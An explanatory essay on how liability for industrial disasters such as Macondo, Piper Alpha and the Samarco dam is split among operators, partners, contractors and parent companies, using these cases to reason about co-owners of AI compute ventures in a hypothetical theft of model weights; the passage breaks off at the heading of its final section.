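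Transocean also lost an argument about the word "operator", which caused so much confusion at Stargate. It claimed that only BP had operated the well and that its own crew just worked the machinery. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that Transocean was an operator too under the relevant part of the Oil Pollution Act, partly because its crew had the practical power to stop a spill by closing the blowout preventer without asking BP. A lawyer drafting an emergency shutdown clause should know about this reasoning, though it would be a stretch to apply it to a host that can cut a developer's power.

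### Who paid

| | Role | Share of fault | Paid to BP | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator, 65 percent | 67 percent | – | $5.5 billion civil, about $4 billion criminal |
| Anadarko | Partner, 25 percent | Not on trial | $4 billion | $159.5 million |
| MOEX | Partner, 10 percent | Not on trial | Nearly $1.1 billion | $90 million settlement |
| Transocean | Rig and crew | 30 percent | – | $1 billion civil, $400 million criminal |
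| Halliburton | Cement and monitoring | 3 percent | – | None under the Clean Water Act |

The table leaves out most of the compensation. BP had paid about $11 billion to individuals and businesses by June 2014, and its civil penalty was part of a later settlement with governments worth more than $20 billion.

On these figures, Anadarko paid about three times as much as Transocean, although Transocean bore 30 percent of the fault and no court found Anadarko careless. Nearly all of Anadarko's money went to BP to settle a dispute over shared costs. The penalty was small by comparison, at exactly $50 per barrel against a maximum of $1,100. *Anadarko Ordered to Pay $159.5 Million for 2010 Gulf Spill* explains that Anadarko did not face the higher fines because Barbier had already ruled that it did not cause the accident, and he would not let the government argue otherwise.

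The government wanted to use e-mails between Anadarko and BP to justify a large penalty. Snow reports in *Judge bars Anadarko e-mails as evidence in Macondo blowout hearing* that Barbier excluded them because Anadarko "had no legal duty to intervene in the well". The exclusion follows from his 2011 ruling, but it also means that the penalty trial never examined what Anadarko, a 25 percent owner, knew about the well and what it did with that information.

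The passive partners were therefore liable under the statutes because they were owners, but their lack of control protected them from findings of fault. A court that followed the 2011 ruling would probably also dismiss a negligence claim against the fund in the theft example. The fund would not share the partners' statutory liability, because none of the three AI safety laws makes a part-owner of a data centre pay for damage done with stolen weights.

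### What the contracts could move

BP had agreed to indemnify Transocean and Halliburton for what they owed to others, and had released them from claims for BP's own losses. Barbier had said before the trial that gross negligence by either company would cancel its release but not its indemnity. He then found both companies negligent but not grossly negligent, so the releases and indemnities remained in force.

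Suppose outsiders had won $1 billion from the three companies for damage from oil released underwater. Based on their shares of fault, BP would owe $670 million, Transocean $300 million and Halliburton $30 million. But BP would pay the full $1 billion because it had indemnified the two contractors. BP also had to cover Transocean's liability to the government for removing the oil. The contractors' finances therefore depended much more on the wording of contracts they had signed years earlier than on the split of fault.

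Gross negligence had a different effect among the partners. Anadarko and MOEX refused to pay BP's bills for the spill, arguing that the operating agreement did not require them to share costs caused by BP's gross negligence. BP wanted a private arbitrator to decide the dispute, and in June 2011 Barbier held that the agreement required arbitration unless BP had given up the right to it. MOEX had settled by then, and Anadarko settled that October.

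Both partners had settled about three years before Barbier found BP grossly negligent. That finding would have given Anadarko a strong case for paying BP nothing, but Anadarko could not have known how the trial would end, and an arbitrator might have disagreed with the judge. Anadarko also remained jointly and severally liable to the public for the entire spill, so BP's agreement to protect it against most damage claims in return for the $4 billion was worth a great deal. Anadarko probably got a good price as well. BP eventually put its total costs at around $65 billion, and a quarter of that would be about $16 billion, although the total includes fines that BP could not have shared.

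The companies could not use their contracts to transfer penalties to each other. Barbier ruled in January 2012 that BP's indemnity did not cover any Clean Water Act penalties that Transocean had to pay, and BP's settlement with Anadarko also excluded fines. A company that could pass its penalties to a partner would have less reason to avoid them. The contracts could not transfer criminal guilt either. BP and a Transocean company pleaded guilty to crimes over the accident, and each admitted that its negligence was a proximate cause.

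### More watchful partners, or fewer small ones?

One view is that passive partners learned from bills of this size to watch operators more closely. Anadarko lost more than $4 billion on a well it did not run, and its shareholders then sued it. Courthouse News reports that they accused the company of deceiving investors before and after the explosion, listing 28 statements as examples in their complaint. A director who remembers this will want to know about more than price when considering the next operator.

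The reply is that joint and several liability mainly drives out small companies. If each owner pays only its own share of a $2 billion spill, a firm worth $400 million that owns 10 percent of the well owes $200 million and survives. If the firm is liable for the whole amount, it could go bankrupt, and its partners would have to cover the rest. Insurers will charge such a firm more, and large companies will prefer partners who can pay. MOEX could settle for nearly $1.1 billion because Mitsui backed it, and few small oil companies have such a parent.

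The reply is convincing about money but less so about safety. Nothing in the findings suggests that either minority partner prevented a mistake at Macondo, so replacing a small passive owner with a large one might reduce the public's protection very little, and it would give victims a better chance of compensation. The public would lose more protection if the small company had useful expertise, as an AI developer with little capital might.

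The claim about watchfulness is strongest before a partner signs, when it can study the operator's record, demand access to data or walk away. After signing, it has a large financial interest in preventing an accident but little power to do so, because the operating agreement gives the operator control of the work. Even if Anadarko had worried about the cement, it would have had no right to order a test. To address this, Norwegian law requires partners to make sure that the operator follows the safety rules.

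## North Sea and Norwegian oil: making partners answer for the operator

Britain's current rules for offshore operators go back to the Piper Alpha disaster. Late on July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil and gas platform, killing 167 men. Occidental, an American oil company, ran the platform for a group of co-owners. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, put the financial losses at £2 billion and say the accident affected a tenth of British oil production.

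### A failed handover

Piper Alpha had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a light and very flammable liquid produced with natural gas. On the day of the accident, a contractor's crew removed pump A's pressure safety valve for testing and closed the open pipe with a metal disc. Pump B kept running. Pump A was also due for an overhaul, but nobody had started the overhaul, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018).

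Each job had its own permit to work, a form that authorises the job and warns everyone else on the platform about it. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* describes how the warning got lost. The supervisor of the valve job suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operating staff how far the work had got. At the change of shift, the outgoing staff discussed the pump but not the valve, and nobody had recorded the valve work in the control room log or the maintenance log. The two permits were not cross-referenced, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

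When pump B failed that evening, the night shift knew only about the overhaul permit. Since the overhaul had not begun, pump A seemed fit to run, and the platform needed it to keep producing. The night shift started it, and gas escaped around the metal disc and ignited. The valve crew had known that the pump was unsafe, but the people in the control room, who could start it, had not. Two neighbouring platforms, one of them run by Texaco, fed the fire by continuing to send oil and gas into the connecting pipelines after the first explosion.

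### The safety case

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had expected it to focus on hardware. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes him as saying he soon found the management of safety "running through everything". Occidental had a permit system, but according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen criticised the company for taking the absence of bad news as a sign that the system worked.

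His main remedy was the safety case. According to Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates, the government accepted that the operator should keep the primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review. Regulations introduced in 1992 require the responsible company, now called the duty holder, to identify what could cause a major accident on its installation, describe the equipment and procedures that prevent it, and show that they reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted the case.

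The duty holder is the operator for a production platform and the owner for a mobile drilling rig. Naming one company for each installation avoids disputes over who "operates" it. Under these rules, Occidental would have had to explain in advance how the same person on Piper Alpha would receive both permits for a pump, and how it would check that this happened.

Even when a company explains its safety procedures well, inspectors still have to check whether anyone follows them. In June 1988, the month before the Piper Alpha disaster, Occidental could probably have written a persuasive description of its permit system, even though workers on the platform often didn't follow it.

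### What Norway asks of a partner

A safety case makes the operator responsible but requires little of its co-owners, while Norwegian law gives them a duty of their own. Each company with a share in a Norwegian production licence is a licensee, and one company runs the work as operator. Under the Petroleum Activities Act and the Framework Regulations, the operator must follow the safety rules and see to it that its contractors do too. The other licensees must see to it that the operator meets both obligations. The Norwegian term is *påseplikt*, the see-to-it duty.

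The safety regulator took the name Havtil in 2024. Before that it was Petroleumstilsynet, or the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) in English. Havtil's *Requirements for operators and licensees* lists what a licensee has to check:

- The operator has a management system that works.
- The operator has enough qualified people.
- The operator deals with problems that concern the authorities.
- Important applications reach the authorities.

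The licensee must do more than read what the operator sends. Havtil's *Responsibilities pursuant to these regulations* explains that the licensee has an independent duty to obtain enough information, must act if it finds a breach, and must audit the operator. It should choose what to examine according to the risk. It also needs a management system that shows how it checks the operator, and staff who can judge the operator's work. These requirements apply to small investors as well as large oil companies.

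In its guidance, Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, expects the operator to take most of the action and accepts that a company can hardly be responsible for a breach if it has no practical control and cannot give instructions. This is a little hard to square with each partner's own duty, as a licensee, to act. The sensible reading is that a partner who finds a corroded pipe must raise it with the operator, vote to fund the repair, and go to the regulator if nothing happens, while the operator replaces the pipe.

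Norwegian law still requires much more of a partner than American negligence law required of Anadarko after the Macondo blowout. A Norwegian partner in Anadarko's position would have to show what it knew about the operator's management of the well and what it did about any breach it found. It could not argue that it had no duty to step in.

The operator cannot hand its duty to another company either. Gassco was the operator of the Heimdal gas facility, but Statoil ran the plant as technical service provider. Havtil's *Order to Statoil Heimdal operations maintenance safety critical equipment pressure safety systems* reports seven breaches of the regulations, including one concerning Gassco's supervision. So the regulator could fault both Statoil for its work and Gassco for its supervision.

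### The audit of Hess

For years, the regulator mostly checked licensees during other supervision, or explained their duties to them as a group. In 2013 it audited one individually for the first time. It chose Hess, an American company, partly because of the size of its stake in the Valhall oil field. Hess owned 64 percent, and BP, the operator, owned the other 36 percent.

Petroleumstilsynet's *Tilsynet med Hess som rettighetshaver i Valhall utvinningstillatelsen* (2013) found that Hess had no working management system for health, safety and the environment. Hess had last updated its procedures in 2010 and followed them only some of the time. It showed the auditors a map of its major risks but could not explain what those risks meant or where they had come from. It held a risk workshop every year but could not produce the results during the audit and did not know whether anyone had taken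 them to BP. Some documents were thought to be with former employees or in a London office that had closed.

The auditors also questioned Hess's practice of lending its drilling and geology experts to BP. Hess believed that this fulfilled its duties both to support the operator and to check on it. The regulator suggested that Hess explain how it kept the two roles apart. An engineer who has spent a year helping BP plan a well knows a lot about it, but may be reluctant to report that the plan is bad.

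In December 2013 the regulator ordered Hess to review all the requirements for managing its activities and to comply with them by May 1, 2014 (PSA, *Order for Hess Valhall*). According to *Hess and licensee responsibilities* (Meland, 2014), Hess introduced new management, risk and document systems, trained its staff, and got the order closed.

Two weeks after the main audit meeting, Hess sent the regulator documents showing that it had audited BP in 2012 and had reviewed the condition of wells with BP. Hess had done more checking than it could at first show. A company that has lost its old audits cannot tell whether the operator fixed the problems they found, and the Hess staff who remembered them had left. Critics who regard the see-to-it duty as paperwork could still cite this case, since the regulator's audit looked at Hess's records and did not examine whether Valhall was safe.

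### Goliat: a partner and a regulator that were slow to act

The Goliat oil platform in the Barents Sea was a harder test of the Norwegian system. Italy's Eni operated it, with Norway's state-controlled oil company, Statoil, as its partner. Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen (2019), found that the regulator had let Eni start using the platform although it was not safe, trusting Eni to have it ready in time. In January 2017, while the platform was operating, the regulator gave notice of an order telling Eni to reassess its plans, priorities and use of resources.

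Later that year the regulator examined how Statoil had handled its role as a partner in Goliat and another field, Martin Linge. Petroleumstilsynet's *Rapport etter tilsyn med Statoil som rettighetshaver i lisenser* (2017) records no breaches and praises Statoil's staff and systems. It says Statoil had been somewhat reactive in the past, getting involved rather late when problems arose, but had learned from this and now joined projects early. It also notes that Statoil had never audited its own work as a licensee.

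Statoil was about as capable a partner as Eni could have had, with long experience of the Norwegian shelf and plenty of engineers. Yet its see-to-it duty did not prevent the Goliat platform from starting up before it was ready. Lateness, which the regulator mentioned only under "other comments", may have mattered more at Goliat than the missing files did at Valhall.

Riksrevisjonen concluded from four case studies that the regulator had little influence on the companies' safety work, that its methods did not help uncover serious problems, and that companies did not always correct breaches. It also criticised the regulator for relying heavily on meetings and written accounts from the companies. The Statoil audit was largely like this, with the company giving presentations and the auditors spot-checking some documents.

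### Europe: replacing the operator

After Macondo, the European Union adopted common rules for offshore oil and gas. *Directive 2013/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires governments to assess a company's technical and financial capacity, including its safety record, before granting it a licence. The applicant must show that it can cover the liabilities that may arise. If the licensees choose the operator, the authorities may object. The operator may not start work until the safety authority has accepted its report on major hazards, which resembles the British safety case.

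Licensees must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that the operator does its job. If the authority decides that the operator is no longer capable, the licensees take over its duties and must propose a replacement without delay. This remedy is stronger than the usual one in a joint operating agreement because a public authority can start the process even if every partner is content with the operator. However, it could suddenly make a passive investor with no engineers responsible for a platform that an oil company had proved unable to run. The investor would need to hire experts, or contract for someone else's, in advance.

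The directive makes licensees financially liable for preventing and repairing environmental damage, even if the operator caused it. It takes its definition of that damage from an older law, which covers harm to nature but not injuries or lost income. A fishing crew that lost a season's catch would have to claim under national law. Governments must set up procedures to handle such claims promptly, but the directive does not guarantee that the claims will succeed.

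### The Black Elk explosion

American offshore rules, much like European ones, first hold the leaseholder and the operator responsible, but they mostly don't extend that responsibility to other companies. In November 2012, an explosion on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico killed three men. Black Elk Energy leased and operated the platform. Wood Group supplied the platform's staff, including the person in charge. The three men worked for Grand Isle Shipyards, which provided the construction crew. An engineering firm had hired Don Moss as an independent inspector to coordinate the work.

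The failure was much like the one on Piper Alpha. The Justice Department's *Black Elk Energy Offshore Operations LLC. Convicted of Worker Safety* describes how the person in charge stopped issuing welding permits and left the task to another Wood Group employee. Neither man inspected the site each day with the construction crew. The permit for November 16 did not list the pipe the crew was about to cut, and Moss did not ask whether anyone had checked the area. Liquid ran out of the pipe, vapour escaped from the oil tank it led to, and the tanks exploded.

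Prosecutors charged Black Elk and its contractors with breaking the offshore safety regulations. In *United States of America v. Don Moss*, a federal appeals court rejected those charges against Grand Isle, Moss and two other men, in an opinion by Judge Edith Jones (2017). The statute allows the government to prosecute "any person" who knowingly and wilfully breaks an offshore safety regulation. But the welding regulations address "You", which they define as a leaseholder, a holder of operating rights, a designated operator or one of a few similar parties. The definition does not mention contractors.

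The government also relied on a regulation that makes the leaseholder, the operator and "the person actually performing the activity" jointly and severally responsible for compliance. Jones disagreed for three main reasons. First, the regulation concerns lease obligations, so she read it as stopping leaseholders from escaping their duties by hiring somebody else. Second, joint and several responsibility belongs to civil law and can fall on a company that did nothing wrong, whereas a crime requires individual fault. Third, for more than 60 years the government had pursued leaseholders and operators under these rules, but not contractors. In 2011 the regulator had told an industry workshop, in capital letters, that "You" in the rules did not include a contractor.

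The last answer is the most convincing, because people should be able to find out what is a crime before they commit it. The first is weaker, because the regulation does name the person doing the work, and the regulator had explained in 1998 that everyone working for a leaseholder "must also comply with our regulations". The court did not decide whether the statute would allow clearer regulations that apply to contractors. JD Supra's *The Courts Strike Down Oilfield Contractor Penalty Liabilities* reports that within three months the same court also ruled in favour of contractors on civil penalties.

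The contractors were still punished under the Clean Water Act. All six defendants, three companies and three individuals, pleaded guilty to violating it, and their fines came to $6,505,000, according to Interior Department OIG's *Negligent Workers Who Triggered Fatal Explosion in Gulf of Mexico Sentenced*. That law applied because oil had reached the sea. If the same explosion had spilled nothing, prosecutors would have needed a charge such as manslaughter, which is usually harder to prove. Black Elk owed $4.2 million of the fines, almost two-thirds, but it was bankrupt, so the government had to seek the money alongside its other unsecured creditors. The offshore regulations did not cover the companies whose staff had issued the permit and cut the pipe, and Black Elk, which they clearly covered, could not pay in full.

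Jones noted that contractors had never needed to price in the risk of penalties, insure against it, study the regulations themselves, or intervene in other companies' work to protect themselves. She was warning about the government's sudden change of policy, but a contractor with nothing at stake under the safety rules also has less reason to question a doubtful permit. Contractors do at least 80 percent of the offshore work in American waters, according to the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), yet the American regulator can require safety management systems only from operators. North Sea regulators can require them from contractors directly.

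| | Norway | EU directive | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Must comply and check its contractors | Needs an accepted report on major hazards; stays responsible for contractors' mistakes | Must comply and answers for its contractors |
| Non-operating partner | Must obtain information, check the operator and act on breaches | Must take reasonable steps to ensure that the operator complies; pays for environmental damage | The regulations cover it if it holds the lease; negligence law gave Anadarko no duty to step in |
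| Contractor | Must comply with the rules itself | Mostly a matter for national law | Outside the offshore safety regulations applied in *Moss*, but subject to general criminal law |

### Do these rules prevent accidents?

The British North Sea has not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such disasters are rare. If one would have happened every 25 years on average without the reforms, there would still have been about a 22 percent chance of none in the 38 years to 2026.

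The American evidence is mixed. After Macondo, a presidential commission recommended the safety case, but the government chose to require safety management systems from operators. The National Academies judged that the industry had become better at managing the risk of a catastrophe, but found the trends in the regulator's accident data inconclusive. Companies had also closed more than 1,800 older wells, which reduces the risk regardless of the rules. The regulator already used a process much like a safety case to approve deepwater projects, and the National Academies credited it with notable success. Extending that process would require many more experts and inspections lasting several days, whereas most now last a day or less.

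Norway's see-to-it duty is even harder to evaluate because it covers every licence, so there are no Norwegian partners without the duty to compare against. The regulator has found no breaches in several recent audits of partners, including those of Concedo in March 2026 and DNO in June. Partners may have improved since the Hess audit, or the audits may be easy to pass. In the current series of audits, the regulator asks companies to show with concrete examples how they use what they know and whether their actions have the intended effect, which is a better test than asking to see a management system.

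Operators object that they have to satisfy the regulator and then each partner about the same equipment. Havtil's *User survey 2025 high level of trust and good results* reports that some respondents find audits resource-intensive but few consider the burden unreasonable. However, the survey covers the regulator's own audits, not partners' audits, and only about half of those asked replied. Partners can limit the duplication by sharing audits and concentrating on the largest risks, and they may have to. Havtil's *DNO Dvalin Nord follow up as licensee* notes that DNO has stakes in 130 licences, and no company of its size could examine all of them closely.

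Partners may also interfere in work they do not understand. A financial investor might insist on a test that delays a more urgent repair, and an operator might agree to avoid a dispute. Norway reduces this danger by leaving daily decisions to the operator and requiring partners to have competent staff. Such staff are expensive, however, and the operator often wants the same experts for the project itself, as happened at Valhall. Good data can help a small partner. Orlen, a Polish energy group, has about 12 percent of several fields in the Yggdrasil development. When Havtil audited Orlen's Norwegian subsidiary, the subsidiary praised the operator for sharing live data and called such sharing essential to its role.

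The see-to-it duty falls on the company that holds the licence and does not extend to its shareholders, even a sole owner. The same audit found that Orlen's head office does not check how its subsidiary performs as a licensee, and that the subsidiary had last audited itself in 2022. The regulator noted that this lack of internal checks could lead to errors, but thought the subsidiary seemed to make up for it by continually improving its management system.

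## The Samarco dam: when a shareholder counts as a polluter

Norway's duty to supervise stops at the company that holds the licence, but an English court has gone further up the chain of ownership. In November 2025 it found the mining group BHP liable for the collapse of a dam in Brazil owned by a Brazilian company, Samarco. A BHP subsidiary held half of Samarco's shares and the Brazilian mining company Vale held the other half. Samarco resembles the project company in the theft example more closely than the Macondo partnership did, because it owned the site, employed the staff and had its own managers. In *BHP Liable In Landmark £36bn Claim Over Mariana Dam Mining Disaster* (2025), the law firm Macfarlanes calls the ruling the first full trial judgment in a case about whether related companies can be liable.

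The Fundão dam held back tailings, the wet sand and clay left over from processing iron ore. It collapsed on November 5, 2015, killing 19 people. More than 40 million cubic metres of waste destroyed a village and flowed more than 600 kilometres down the River Doce to the Atlantic. More than 600,000 claimants, including people, businesses and towns, sued BHP in England, where one of its two parent companies was based. Judge Finola O'Farrell (2025), in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited & Anor*, applied Brazilian law and found BHP liable on two separate grounds.

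### How the two owners ran Samarco

A shareholder agreement from 2000 gave BHP and Vale two directors and two alternates each on Samarco's board. The owners could agree on a position before a board meeting and instruct their directors to follow it. If a director refused, the meeting stopped and the owners could decide the matter themselves. The agreement called Samarco's executive team independent, but the board chose the chief executive and had to confirm the other executives.

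Most proposals failed unless both owners agreed, but a deadlock over expansion ended in favour of expanding if the funding and certain other conditions were in place. In December 2010, Vale wanted to delay a project to raise Samarco's production by 39 percent. The new plant had no environmental approval yet, and key agreements on tailings disposal were missing. Some people at BHP worried that they would have to use the deadlock rule, but Vale changed its mind and the board approved the project in April 2011.

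An owner with a safety objection could therefore slow Samarco's growth but might not be able to stop it. Under the agreement, technical deadlocks went to an independent expert, which would have been a better way to settle a dispute about whether the dam could hold more waste.

BHP and Vale each had at least one member on every committee and subcommittee of Samarco's board. Samarco had no internal auditors and relied on those of its owners. From 2013, BHP also assessed Samarco's risks itself, and made members of its own staff responsible for the risk of a dam failure and for testing the safety controls every year. The subsidiary that held BHP's shares in Samarco could not have done this work alone, since it had no employees in May 2012.

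### What reached BHP about the dam

Samarco raised the dam in steps, building each step partly on the tailings already behind it. In the original design, well-drained sand held back a finer, weaker waste called slimes. The sand therefore had to stay dry, and a "beach" of sand at least 200 metres wide had to separate the slimes from the dam's crest.

The main drains failed in 2009, and their replacement did not drain the whole dam. In 2012 Samarco moved the left side of the crest back, eventually by 150 metres, because a damaged drainage tunnel underneath could not bear more weight. The change put the growing dam on top of slimes, and nobody produced a proper design for it. Experts whom Samarco and its owners hired after the collapse concluded that the dam's weight had squeezed the slimes sideways, which loosened the wet sand above until it suddenly flowed like a liquid.

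BHP's staff received several warnings in the two and a half years before the collapse.

| Date | What BHP's staff received | What BHP's staff did or recorded |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | A rating of "requires significant improvement" for the dam-failure risk | A BHP risk manager asked whether the rating and the remedies were right, and noted that a failure could kill many more people than assumed |
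| December 2013 | Board slides showing a beach of 176 metres | BHP's 2013 audit recorded at least 200 metres |
| January 2014 | A report by independent dam experts that drainage on the left side was inadequate | A BHP project manager sent his notes to colleagues but left the problem out of his control tests |
| November 2014 | A further report, after serious cracking in August, linking poor drainage to a possible rupture | The same manager gave Samarco's analysis of how the dam could fail a "pass" |
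| December 2014 | Board slides showing a beach of 130 metres | BHP did not require Samarco to restore the beach |

BHP had the warnings and people qualified to understand them, but its tests and audits suggested that the controls were working. BHP checked much more than Anadarko apparently did at Macondo, but its checks did not stop Samarco from raising the dam.

### BHP's case: a shareholder in an independent company

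BHP argued that it had neither owned nor run the dam, and that its appointees at Samarco had only done what a controlling shareholder's appointees normally do. Samarco had its own risk managers and a large team of dam engineers, supported by outside specialists. According to BHP, its risk register measured its own exposure as an investor, and its audits gave Samarco's managers a periodic outside assessment. BHP also argued that nobody could have foreseen the collapse, because engineers did not widely recognise sideways squeezing as a trigger and had no established test for it.

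The first part of this defence has some force. Both sides accepted that having and using a controlling shareholder's power does not by itself create liability. O'Farrell thought an owner who voted only on matters such as strategy, executive pay and dividends would probably not be responsible for what the company did.

BHP's own documents showed that its involvement went much further, which made it hard for BHP to describe Samarco as independent. In 2005 its board approved $589 million for BHP's share of a new Samarco plant, one day before Samarco's board approved the project. A former BHP executive confirmed that BHP's appointees could not have voted for the plant without that approval. Consultants later recommended that Samarco act on its owners' decisions and not pursue a purpose of its own, and Samarco wrote this model into its governance document in 2014.

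### Liable as a polluter

Brazil's environmental law holds polluters strictly liable, and it counts anyone "directly or indirectly" responsible for the polluting activity as a polluter. Brazilian courts have no fixed list of who is responsible, but O'Farrell drew four factors from their decisions: control over the activity, creating its risks or taking part in it, financing it, and profiting from it.

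She found all four. BHP controlled Samarco jointly with Vale, took part in its operations and risk management, and funded its expansions or helped arrange the funding. It also received an average of about $500 million a year from Samarco. BHP did not dispute that Samarco's mining and waste storage had caused the damage, so she held BHP strictly liable.

BHP then argued that victims should have to sue Samarco first and could collect from BHP only if Samarco did not pay. The judge held that Brazilian law gives this protection to public bodies but not to private companies. Samarco's limited liability did not protect BHP either. Polluters are jointly and severally liable, and BHP can seek contributions from the others after paying.

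### Liable for its own fault

The claimants also won under Brazil's Civil Code, which required them to prove that BHP itself had been careless and that this was a direct cause of the collapse. BHP argued that a failure to act is unlawful only if a statute or contract required the action. O'Farrell held that a duty can also arise when someone creates a risk or takes responsibility for it. In one Brazilian precedent, a farmer lawfully replaced a gate with a wire fence but put up no warning sign. A motorcyclist hit the fence and died, and the court held the farmer liable because he had created the danger.

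The judge attributed the knowledge of BHP's staff to the parent companies because their board had delegated authority down the chain to those staff. This step can be challenged, since a project manager's notes may never reach a board. But the case did not depend only on middle managers, because the president of BHP's iron ore business attended both Samarco board meetings at which the slides showed that the beach was too narrow.

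She did not accept that the collapse was unforeseeable. The Law Gazette quotes her conclusion that it was "imprudent" to keep raising the dam without a proper written stability analysis, given the wet tailings and the repeated seepage and cracking. Mining Weekly's *BHP liable for 2015 Brazil dam collapse, UK court rules* reports her finding that continuing to raise the dam was the "direct and immediate cause" of the collapse. Even without knowing exactly how the dam would fail, an owner could see that it needed checking before it was raised further.

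A third claim, based on Brazilian company law, failed. That law forbids controlling shareholders from abusing their power, but O'Farrell held that they owe this duty to the company and its other shareholders, and that neighbours cannot sue over a breach.

### Appeals, damages and settlements

BHP wanted to appeal, arguing that the judge had failed to deal with important parts of its case. O'Farrell (2026), in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, refused permission on January 19, which left BHP free to ask the Court of Appeal directly. She also ordered BHP to pay £43 million towards the claimants' legal costs, but not until the appeal process had ended.

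The judgment settled liability but awarded no damages. The claimants' lawyers have valued the claims at up to £36 billion ($48 billion), according to Mining Weekly. The law firm Hausfeld wrote after the judgment that a second phase, on causation and the size of the losses, was due to start in October 2026. A third phase might follow, in which individuals would have to prove their losses.

The claimants have meanwhile been fighting over who should represent them. *Brazil Dam Victims Lose Lawyer Swap on 12 October* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that an English court ruled on October 12 that a committee of victims could not replace their law firm. *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* (Parreiras, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear the dispute, which affects 442,000 people. The appeal does not concern BHP's liability.

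In October 2024, Samarco and its owners agreed to a settlement with Brazil's public authorities worth 170 billion reais, about £22 billion. It ended most of the Brazilian lawsuits but left individuals, towns, and indigenous and traditional communities free to sue. Those who accept compensation under it must drop their claims abroad, and some claimants in the English case have done so. BHP and Vale have agreed to share any liability, so Vale will bear part of any English award even though the claimants did not sue it in England.

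Brazil's criminal courts have treated Samarco's owners differently from the company. Fonseca (2026), in *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse*, reports that an appeals court convicted Samarco and three of its former managers but left the acquittals of BHP and Vale in place.

### How American and English law test a parent's control

The US Supreme Court set a narrower rule in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about who should pay to clean up a Michigan chemical plant under the Superfund law. A parent company can be liable if it abused its subsidiary's separate legal status or operated the plant itself. To count as an operator, it must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", not just control the subsidiary.

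The court considered it normal for an investor to monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies. It also presumed that a director who sits on both companies' boards acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. But it sent the case back to the lower courts, partly because one of the parent's managers, who held no post at the subsidiary, had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs.

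BHP would have had a better chance of avoiding liability under this test. Its votes on Samarco's board and its approval of budgets would have mattered little, and the claimants would have had to show that BHP's own people directed how Samarco stored its tailings. BHP's work on the dam's safety controls might have been enough to show this, but a court could also have decided that the work was only monitoring.

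English law applies ordinary negligence principles to parent companies. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued the parent of a copper mining company over polluted water. The UK Supreme Court therefore asked how far the parent had taken over, intervened in, controlled, supervised or advised on the running of the mine. A parent that writes a safety policy for its whole group may owe the neighbours a duty of care if it trains its subsidiaries to follow the policy and enforces it, or if it publicly claims to supervise them but doesn't.

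The court went a little further in *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), a case two Niger Delta communities brought over oil spills. It held that a parent's legal power over its subsidiary is only the starting point, and that the important question is how far the parent took over or shared the management of the relevant activity. A parent can do this even if the subsidiary keeps the formal authority to decide.

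BHP's committees, audits and risk controls fit these English tests fairly well. However, both decisions only allowed the claims to continue and did not find either parent liable, so they show what a claimant may argue without settling what would be enough to win at trial.

### Does the law reward staying ignorant?

If liability depends on control, a partner that supervises safety also creates evidence against itself. Before 2013, BHP largely copied Samarco's risk reports into its register. It then started to assess the risks itself. This was better practice, but O'Farrell cited the new system as evidence that BHP had taken responsibility for the risks. Since the judgment, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) has advised companies to have clear oversight frameworks and to manage the risks of dangerous operations. The advice is sensible, but following it creates records that a claimant's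 lawyer would ask for first.

According to BHP's operating manual, the company could influence appointments and apply some of its own standards at an "independent joint venture" such as Samarco, but had little or no direct influence over a venture run by somebody else. A cautious lawyer might now advise an investor to choose the second kind of venture and leave safety to its partner.

The theft example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose the investment fund can cut the annual chance of a theft from 1 percent to 0.5 percent by supervising security. Suppose also that, after a theft, a court that looks at control would be 60 percent likely to make the fund pay the full $5 billion if the fund had supervised security, and 5 percent likely if it had not.

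| Expected cost per year | The fund stays away | The fund supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the victims | $50 million | $25 million |
| The fund's liability if it depends on control | $2.5 million | $15 million |
| The fund's liability if owners always pay | $50 million | $25 million |

Supervision would prevent $25 million of harm a year but add $12.5 million to the fund's expected liability. A theft could also cost the fund its $400 million stake, but supervision reduces that expected loss by only $2 million a year. The probabilities are invented, but supervision increases expected liability whenever it raises the chance of being liable by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of an accident.

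There are good replies to this argument. The court found BHP at fault for letting Samarco keep building after the warnings, not for auditing the dam. A partner that had acted on those warnings might have prevented both the collapse and the lawsuit. A partner that controls a venture also cannot safely protect itself by refusing to read the reports, because the court considered what BHP should have known as well as what it knew.

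These replies work best against a partner that already has control. But an investor can avoid control from the start by giving up board seats, audit rights and the power to set standards. Under *Bestfoods*, monitoring is fairly safe legally but intervening is riskier, so a partner might collect reports on a danger and do nothing about it. In England, a partner that wants to avoid liability has a reason not to enforce a safety policy or talk about one in public.

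Strict liability weakens the incentive because it removes the need to prove what a partner knew. In her January ruling, O'Farrell said that BHP's knowledge was part of the evidence but was not required to hold it liable as a polluter. Under Brazilian law, financing and profit also count toward liability, and an investor can hardly give those up. But owning shares is not enough by itself to make an investor liable, so one that keeps its distance has some protection.

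The rule in the last row of the table goes further, and American oil spill law already applies a similar rule to companies that lease a well. A duty to supervise, as in Norway, instead makes it a breach for a partner to stay away. A legislature could also bar the use of a partner's safety audits as evidence of control, while letting victims use them to show that the partner ignored a warning.

### What carries over to a compute venture

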